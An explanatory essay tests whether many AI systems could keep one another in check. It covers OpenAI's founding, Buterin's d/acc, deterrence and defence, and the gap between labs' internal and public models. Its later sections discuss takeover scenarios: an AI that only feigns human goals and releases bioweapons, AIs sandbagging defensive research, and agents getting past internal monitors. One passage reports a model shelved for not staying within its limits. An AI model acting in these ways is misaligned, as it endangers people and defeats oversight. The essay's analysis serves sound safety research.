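# Unreleased AI Models and the Argument That Many AIs Will Keep One Another in Check

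## What is the argument that many AI systems will keep one another in check?

The balance-of-power argument is the claim that no AI system, and no owner of one, can dominate while others have systems of comparable strength. People who make it usually grant that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but they expect the harm to be limited because many people and organisations will have AI, and anyone who turns a system against the rest of the world will be opposed by all the other systems. The argument resembles an older idea in international politics, that states ally against whichever power threatens to dominate them.

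According to the balance-of-power argument, the world can survive some AI systems going wrong and some owners being malicious, much as it survives fraudulent companies and aggressive states, provided that the rest are strong enough to contain them. A good outcome would require much more if one system, or one group that controls it, got so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Writers on AI call such a system a singleton. Everything would then depend on whether that system had good goals or its owner had good intentions, and nobody would get a second try.

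### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI, now one of the leading labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models), started as a non-profit in December 2015, and this argument was a large part of why it was founded. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording seems to have been more cautious. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's website that week, and there it ends "as is possible safely".

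Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the two co-chairs, had agreed on the idea months before. In a June 2015 email that The Decoder reproduced, Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk replied that he agreed on every point. Part of his motive was fear of a rival, Google's AI lab DeepMind. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he attributed a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" to DeepMind and worried that its founder, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship.

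The fullest public version of the argument came when the journalist Steven Levy asked the two men whether an open AI would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected the same of AI: "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

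The argument assumes that most owners of AI systems are decent, that their systems add up to a joint force, and that no single system is stronger than the rest combined. It depends most on the third assumption, since Altman himself conceded that having many systems does not help against one a billion times stronger.

Objections came within days. Gizmodo's *Musk's Plan to Save the World From Advanced AI* compared the plan to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun, "applied to a world where guns don't even exist yet". The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2015) gave a more careful reply in *Should AI Be Open?*. He thought the plan made sense if AI climbs slowly from below human ability to above it, because many owners will then have roughly equal systems. He thought it made little sense in a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to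 something far beyond humans within weeks, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls the AIs. He also argued that openness gives a careless developer everything a careful one has learned, and the careless one moves faster. He acknowledged that a corporation might secretly build an AI more powerful than the US government, which he called "sort of scary", but he considered this a much smaller danger than extinction.

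The founders did not plan to release everything. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a November 2015 email in which Altman said the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) quoted its co-founder Ilya Sutskever telling Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the organisation got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI chose these emails during a legal fight with Musk, so the selection serves its side. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a plan to release each new system to everyone as soon as it existed.

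### Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, discussed this argument in his widely read essay *My techno-optimism* in late 2023. In 2024 he put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, but he was at least as worried about who would end up in charge. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reports Twitter polls by Buterin in which majorities in all nine cases preferred a ten-year delay of highly advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. Clark called the polls extremely unscientific, though probably informative. Buterin wrote that many people conclude from this preference that lots of companies should develop lots of AIs, so that none grows far more powerful than the others and "a balance of power" lasts even when AIs become superintelligent.

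Buterin described that theory without endorsing it, and proposed something different. According to Unchained, he faulted both camps in the AI debate for plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His alternative is d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) argues that society should speed up technologies that improve its ability to defend itself, ahead of those that improve its ability to do harm. It should also favour technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it in an elite that decides right and wrong for everyone. His models for this kind of defence are democratic Switzerland and Zomia, the historically near-stateless highlands of Southeast Asia. He contrasts these with feudalism, in which lords with castles protected people but also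 ruled them.

The essay illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic, in a passage available in English on ChainCatcher. Strong air filtration has already cut transmission of a new disease. Air testers sound an alarm when they detect the virus, and about 60 per cent of people then wear masks and stay at home if they test positive. This brings the number of people each patient infects below one. An outbreak that could have been five times worse than COVID-19 dies away within two months, without anyone having to find or punish whoever released the virus.

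According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), which summarises the same essay, Buterin wants two things besides defence: legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut global computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

### Deterrence and defence

Altman, in his answer to Levy, and Buterin, in his pandemic story, both argue that spreading AI widely would bring safety, but they give different reasons.

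In the deterrence strand, an AI or its owner does not try to dominate because it expects its rivals to combine against it and win. The AI researcher Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, supports this with evolutionary theory. When one species does very well, every other species gains by specialising against it. Its advantage shrinks, species with unrelated strategies do better, and the ecosystem settles into a mixture of many species. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge treats coalition politics as the same process: "If some guy is taking over, you all band together to beat him."

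The analogy is a good one, but counter-adaptation takes generations and works only if the successful species cannot wipe out its competitors first. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) distinguishes an oligopoly, in which a small number of distinct AIs compete in a "semi-stable equilibrium", from a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs. A handful of leading labs looks much more like the oligopoly, where the defection or defeat of one member can upset the whole arrangement.

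The defence strand of the argument relies on AI-enabled defence, which means using AI to find weaknesses, detect attacks and protect people faster than attackers can exploit those weaknesses, so that attacks fail. The standard example is software, where a program that finds security flaws is as useful to developers as to intruders, but developers can run it before they release the code. Because this kind of defence does not depend on threats, it also works against attackers who do not fear retaliation or cannot be identified. The strands reinforce each other, because an attack that will probably fail is less tempting.

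A simple inequality shows how they fit together. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the strongest system and $s_i$ the strength of each of the others. Dominance fails when

$$\sum_{i \in C} s_i > k\, s_1$$

where $C$ is the set of owners who actually resist and $k$ is how much strength resisters need per unit of attacking strength. Deterrence is about getting enough strong members into $C$. Defensive technology lowers $k$. The formula is crude, since a thousand weak systems may not add up to one strong one, but it makes it easier to see what has to be true for the argument to hold. Four things are usually left unstated.

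| Assumption | What deterrence needs | What defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable capability | The others' systems can jointly stop or badly hurt the strongest one | Defenders' tools find most of what the attacker's tools can find |
| Access in time | Rivals already hold those systems when someone makes a bid for power | Defenders have the tools long enough before an attack to repair, install and rehearse |
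| Knowledge of the other side | Rivals know roughly what the strongest party has and notice when it acts; that party knows that they can respond | Defenders know which kinds of attack have become possible |
| Willingness to act | Rivals accept the cost and risk of a confrontation | Companies, governments and households pay for protection before anything has happened |

Buterin himself doubts the assumption that the AIs will have comparable capability. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in 2024 that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but under faster-than-exponential growth a small lead widens. Suppose that one lab's system has strength 1.1 and another's 1.0. If both double every year, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. If instead each system's rate of growth is proportional to the square of its strength, $dx/dt = x^2$, then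 $x(t) = 1/(1/x_0 - t)$. The lead is 22 per cent at $t = 0.5$ and 83 per cent at $t = 0.8$, and at $t = 0.9$ the leader is eleven times as strong. Buterin thought that a sudden breakthrough would be worse still, since whoever found it could use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. He asked whether the competitors would really "roughly stay within sight of each other in the race". Nobody knows which growth curve applies, and real growth would hit limits of hardware and money well before strength became infinite, as it does in the formula.

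Timely access matters even if capabilities eventually converge. In *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover, Buterin (2025) accepts that a superb bug finder available only to the attacker would find many flaws in the short term. He is optimistic about the later stage, when developers have such tools too.

Knowledge gets less attention, although deterrence is hardly possible without it. A coalition cannot form against a threat that its members have not noticed, and the strongest party will not hold back because of forces it does not know about. Fortune reported in 2026 that Musk wants rival labs to review one another's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort. Such reviews would supply some of this knowledge, but they would miss any model that a lab uses but never releases.

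Willingness is the most political of the four. Each rival would rather have another one confront the leader, and a company that sells services to the leader, or hopes to merge with it, may not want to confront it at all. Defenders have a milder form of the same problem, because money spent on defending against an attack that never comes looks wasted.

### How a model reaches the public

Whether these assumptions hold depends a good deal on who has a model and when they have it. A lab trains a model by running a learning algorithm over huge quantities of data on thousands of chips. Training produces a file of numerical parameters, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

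Next, the lab usually deploys the model internally, using it for its own work, such as programming and AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The internal version can differ from the one customers eventually get in its safeguards and in what the company permits it to do.

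After that, the lab may choose a restricted release, which gives access only to selected outsiders, such as vetted security teams or a government agency. A public release opens the model to anyone through an app or a paid interface, but the weights stay on computers the lab controls, so it can monitor use, refuse requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take it back.

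A lab can skip stages or stop at any of them. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, would stay inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as they were in use. They argued that researchers' labour is the scarcest in an AI company, so a model that does some of it helps the company build the next model. The company furthest ahead would gain most from this and would have a motive to cut back outside access so that competitors did not share the benefit. They acknowledged that there is little public information on how labs use their own models.

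The internal frontier is the most capable model inside a lab at a given time, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that the general public can use at that time. The internal-public gap is the difference between them, measured in months or in capability.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

People often call any unreleased model "hidden", but the word covers three situations that weaken the balance-of-power argument in different ways.

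If a lab has a model that nobody outside knows about, all four assumptions are in doubt, because rivals cannot match, study or resist a model they do not suspect exists. They may still prepare for one, since any competent lab assumes that its competitors are working on something better than what they sell.

Outsiders may also know about an unreleased model because the lab has announced it, published test results or suffered a leak. They can then prepare, and governments can ask questions. But outsiders cannot run the model on their own software to see what it would find, and they depend largely on the lab's account of what it can do.

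In the third situation, a lab shares a model with a few chosen recipients through a restricted release. Some defenders then have the model itself, and everyone else depends on how well the lab chose them and how quickly their work spreads. Whether such programmes close the gap for cyber defenders is an empirical question. A single model can pass through all three situations in a few months, and outsiders may know that it exists without knowing about the one ability that matters.

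The balance-of-power argument depends on people outside the leading lab having AI systems comparable to the strongest one, but the strongest system at any given time may be one that only its maker can use. If deterrence and defence both require others to have comparable systems in time, an unreleased model might have no equal opponent until others have a system that matches it.

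## How far ahead of public models are labs' internal models?

How long an unreleased model goes without an equal depends on how far labs' internal models are ahead of public ones, which nobody outside the labs can measure directly. For a few models, outsiders know some of the dates on which the lab began using the model, other people learned of it, and customers could buy it. These cases suggest a gap of several months at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the best-documented examples, but they are a much poorer guide to the gap in capability.

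### The dated cases

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. GPT-5, the flagship it released in early August, was a different model. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* at the end of August that the olympiad model would not reach the public for months. Its lead may have been limited to competition mathematics, since a model that excels there need not be better at programming or anything else.

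Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. It instead gave access to selected technology partners under the name Project Glasswing.

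Four months after internal use began, the public still could not use the model, and Anthropic had already published a system card for a successor, Claude Mythos 5. The US government caused some of that summer's other delays. AI Futures Notes mentions export controls on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and a restriction on the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. It began rolling out the previous model, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The next flagship available to the public was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026)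 describes as the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

The mathematics results of that autumn are a different kind of evidence because anyone can inspect them. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of verified theorems.

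Anthropic's result has been checked more thoroughly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released only the Lean code, which is 17 million lines long. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people must confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no extra assumptions.

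Within about a day, two organisations at the centre of the Lean community, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the proof, to rule out tricks hidden in the original files. That is very strong verification for a proof that no human has read through. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge acknowledges that he has not mastered parts of the mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the status of the checks was still changing on 22 November. To award its million-dollar prize for the problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, general acceptance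 by mathematicians and a two-year wait, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof is limited evidence of the gap between the internal model and public ones. Alpöge's note did not identify the version of Claude he used, but four days later the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) called it an unreleased "research" version. Alpöge also steered the work. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. By his account, he found a substitute for the step that does not carry over, while Claude worked out a crucial detail and "far outpaced" him near the end. Measuring the gap would require giving a public model the same problem and the same expert guide.

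Outsiders have had one close look at unreleased models that the developer was not promoting. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR listed three recent unreleased models under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. The oldest had therefore been unreleased for at least three months. Because of the code names, it is impossible to tell whether any of them has since been released as a product.

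| Model | Earliest known internal date | Outsiders learn of it | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | – | July 2025 | Unreleased at the end of August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Selected partners from 7 April; not public in late June |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | By 28 September 2026 | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | – | September 2026 | Unreleased on 6 October |
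| Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | Training ended between July and October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | In use by mid-November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November |

A dash marks a date that the sources above do not give. Half the rows have one in the column that matters most.

The wait for a particular model can also differ from the gap between the best internal and best public models. A rival can close that gap by releasing an equally good model while the original remains unreleased. On the other hand, a lab may have a better model than the one it has disclosed.

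### What Axios's sources said

On 24 November Axios published the broadest claim so far. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly", and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The article does not name the models or give test scores or dates.

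A report like this can show that a belief is common among people close to the work. It draws on two dozen sources, too many for one disgruntled employee or one misunderstanding to explain the story. Both companies replied at some length, and neither disputed the claim about capability in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

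These reports can't establish the size of the gap. "Far more powerful" could describe a model that solves open problems in mathematics but is only slightly better at office work. The sources may be repeating one another, and someone familiar with a debate about a model may not have used it. Sources who want development to slow have a reason to stress the danger, and those who hold shares in a lab gain when outsiders believe it has something extraordinary in reserve.

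The comparison also depends on when it was made. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the article appeared. Mynavi News reports that Astra scored 62 points on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against about 57 for the September flagship, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65. A source who formed an impression in October was comparing internal models with weaker public models than those available when the article appeared.

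### The size of the gap

OpenAI has published one internal measurement that covers both released and unreleased models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's base models, before any further training, predict text they have not seen. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average

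$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment $x_i$ that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, Pachocki wrote, it began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right fragment rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

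The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. So, by OpenAI's own data, its best internal model was ahead of the one it had just released. But perplexity is a poor measure of the size of that gap. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from training after the base model was finished. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but does not rule out.

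A rough conversion from months to capability is possible with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a gap of $m$ months is worth $14m/12$ points:

- three months, 3.5 points
- four months, the minimum wait for Mythos Preview, a little under 5 points
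- six months, 7 points

Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and GPT-5 differ by about 8 points, so a four-month gap would be a bit more than half the difference between those two models.

This may be too low, because progress inside the labs seems to have sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained points since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the index, and at 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. Multiplying the four-month figure by these factors gives roughly 6.5 to 9 points, which is probably too high because Epoch's 14 points a year already include some of the recent acceleration. For a four-month gap, 5 to 9 points seems a fair guess, but it assumes that the held-back model is on the trend,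 and labs may hold back precisely the models that jump above it.

People who rely on open-weight models are further behind. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best ones it could test by about three months on average, though the gap may have changed in the year since. Its tests left out most internal models, so the four-month gap between the best public and internal models must be added. That puts open-weight models about seven months behind the best internal models, or about 8 points at Epoch's rate.

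### Why labs keep models inside

The most ordinary reason for the gap is that a new model isn't ready. Delaney and Acharya note with approval that staff spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before release.

Labs also hold models back because they consider them dangerous. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it feared what users would do with it, while the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior. Keeping a model from the public prevents public misuse, but it does much less about a model that itself behaves dangerously, because the lab's own staff and computers are still exposed to it.

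There is less evidence on cost. A model that needs a lot of computing power per answer can be worth running for a few hundred researchers long before it makes sense as a product for millions of people. OpenAI's releases show how much effort goes into making models cheap enough for wide use. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $6.24 for its predecessor, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old flagship's score for about a dollar.

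The last motive is to keep an advantage over rivals. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that labs would keep their best systems for speeding up their own research, and METR's findings at Anthropic fit the prediction. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration there comes from the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that number is. After a release, competitors could also use the model to speed up their own research, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). AI Futures Notes regards speeding up everyone else as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, and reports that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

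Even information about a model has commercial value. Pachocki wrote that publishing the perplexity figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's removal of evidence from METR's report, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Sometimes the reason for secrecy is more mundane. According to Mint, Alpöge found his proof late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares.

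Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, since a lab that withholds a model for safety also keeps a research tool that its rivals lack. But shelving a flagship a few weeks before its planned release costs a company sales, which is some evidence that the safety concern about GPT-6.1 Astra was real.

### Is the gap widening?

There is no clear sign that the gap, measured in months, has grown. Long waits between training and release go back to at least 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released it seven months later, in March 2023, and METR's data include an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. In 2026, OpenAI's flagship releases of September and November were only eleven weeks apart.

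The capability gap has probably grown, because a month of progress now seems to be worth more. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a reading that its public models alone would allow, in which there was one jump, at Mythos, and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The statistical support for this is weaker than it sounds. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

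In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount.

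### What outsiders cannot know

No outsider can know how capable the labs' best internal models are today. Even METR had access to only one company, Anthropic, and that access ended on 29 October. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the resulting report. The published cases include almost nothing about unreleased models at Google or Chinese labs. They are also a biased sample, since outsiders hear of an unreleased model mainly when a lab wants to show a result, needs to explain a decision or suffers a leak.

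Even the labs don't know everything their models can do. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A lab can have a model for weeks before anyone there tries a prompt that reveals one of its abilities.

Labs may also give the public a more confident account than their internal one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the private version, which METR read, that its central estimate was just below two and that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from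 the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the public could read this, nearly four months after 15 July, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

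## Does the balance fail if only the leader has the newest model?

Labs use their best models for weeks or months before anyone outside can. People who think this defeats the balance-of-power argument are relying on several claims at once:

1. Only other AI systems that can resist the strongest system keep it in check.
2. To resist it, those systems must be nearly as strong.
3. The leader (the lab with the strongest internal frontier, or the AI system inside it) uses its newest system before anyone else has an equal.
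4. Therefore, until others catch up, nothing keeps the strongest system in check.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it doesn't yet show that the balance fails. A lab could use an unmatched model to write software for three months, only for its rivals to catch up with nothing important having changed. The balance fails only if the leader can do something in those months that others cannot undo later. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether it can.

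### Checks other than rival AIs

Premise 1 is too strong, because rival AI systems are not the only restraint on a powerful one. A lab's models run in data centres that need electricity, chips and staff. A government that learned of a plot could cut the power or arrest the plotters, and employees could refuse to help or go to the press.

Labs also watch their own models. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The lab also runs these checks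 on its agents, so they would be of little use if the lab's own leaders were the problem.

All these restraints depend on people noticing what is happening and still being needed. They would weaken if AI could do the employees' work, get past the monitors or persuade officials that nothing was wrong. The premise is therefore doubtful for 2026 models but becomes more plausible as models improve.

### The exchange over AI 2027

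In July 2025, several people who had thought hard about AI takeover argued over how strong the AIs resisting one have to be. They were discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published that April with Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI that only appears to share human goals. By 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, and drones kill the survivors.

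Buterin objected that in this scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argued that the second-strongest AI would be enough for defence, because if the strongest can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then.

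Buterin's arithmetic for airborne disease shows why a weaker system might be enough. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, so a patient who would have infected 18 people would infect only one. Buterin thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. The factors are guesses, they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures, and an engineered disease could be worse than any existing one. But none of the measures requires the defenders to outthink the attacker. Buterin wrote that a war fought with AI-designed diseases would still be extremely dangerous, but that a high probability of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already held a comfortable position.

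He named three preconditions:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control run physical security.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
- It does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin also conceded that defence is "unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". So his argument doesn't need the other systems to be nearly as strong as the leader's, but they can't be far behind.

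Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments and agreed with parts of it. He wrote that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, including one using bioweapons. But he doubted that such a rival would exist in time, because he expected progress to be so fast that "a six-month lead is probably too big of a lead". The stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders had missed, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

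Kokotajlo added a condition that Buterin's argument mostly leaves out: at least one of those companies must have an AI that really is on humanity's side. Making an AI trustworthy takes extra time, called the alignment tax, which Kokotajlo expected to exceed three months. If he is right, the lab whose model could be trusted as a defender would be too far behind for its help to be useful.

He also thought that surviving an attack isn't enough to win. Even if France's power grid and networks resisted hacking, France could still lose to an army of robots and drones built by the combined industry of the United States and China.

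Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thought the six-month figure mattered much less. He replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover, so a delay of six months "seems fine". He concluded that a world in which only one lab makes its AI trustworthy is safer than it looks, as long as governments don't merge all the labs into a single project.

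Davidson's reply is only a few sentences long, and whether it works depends on a quantity he did not discuss. Let $\ell$ be the lag before someone else has a comparable system, $D$ the time they then need to build defences with it, and $T$ the time the leader needs to reach a position that nobody can reverse. The others can respond in time if

$$\ell + D < T.$$

Slow physical processes help only when they slow the attacker more than the defenders. Suppose the attacker's time $T$ is three years and the defenders' time $D$ is one year. A six-month lag is then harmless, and cutting it to three months makes little difference. If the defenders also need three years, they lose at any lag unless they start before they have the leader's tools. They could do so with air filters and germ-killing lamps, which already exist. If $T$ is two months, as it might be for an attack on software, a three-month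 lag is already too long.

Kokotajlo's other comments give a reason to think $T$ is short even when the attack is slow. In *AI 2027* the superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, which fits Davidson's view that takeover takes years. But Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leading companies buy their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business with better products. By the time the weapons are ready, no independent second-strongest AI is left. This seems a better argument than the six-month figure, which he offered as a hunch, but it requires governments to let the mergers happen.

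Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, made an objection that does not depend on the length of the lag. In the scenario, AIs would invent all the defensive technology, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence would hinder those AIs, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He added that having hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, since they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

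Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back without being noticed. A lab could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had included, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the lab could then train it to stop. Kokotajlo replied that most people don't want OpenAI to amass unaccountable power, and experts could easily list governance reforms that it has not adopted, yet nobody treats the missing reforms as proof of bad intent. He argued that staff at OpenBrain would likewise struggle to tell an AI with odd priorities from a hostile one. Davidson himself thought a lab was unlikely to go to this much trouble.

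Demski's objection is the hardest to answer on Buterin's terms, because Buterin ranks systems by strength and treats the second-strongest as a defender. If the second-strongest AI would rather join the strongest, its strength doesn't help the defence. The objection is much weaker when the danger is a human owner with an obedient AI, because a rival lab's obedient AI would have no reason of its own to sabotage the defence.

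Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, made a shorter complaint in the same thread, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He wrote that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI should explain why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. This is a single example, but it fairly illustrates that defenders with strong enough tools still have to use them before the harm arrives.

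### What a fixed lag is worth

The third premise, that the leader uses its best system before others have one as good, is well supported if "others" means the public, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview showed. OpenAI's staff may likewise have had GPT-6 Astra for five or six weeks before its release in early September 2026. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from about $150 in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff got access to the new model in late July.

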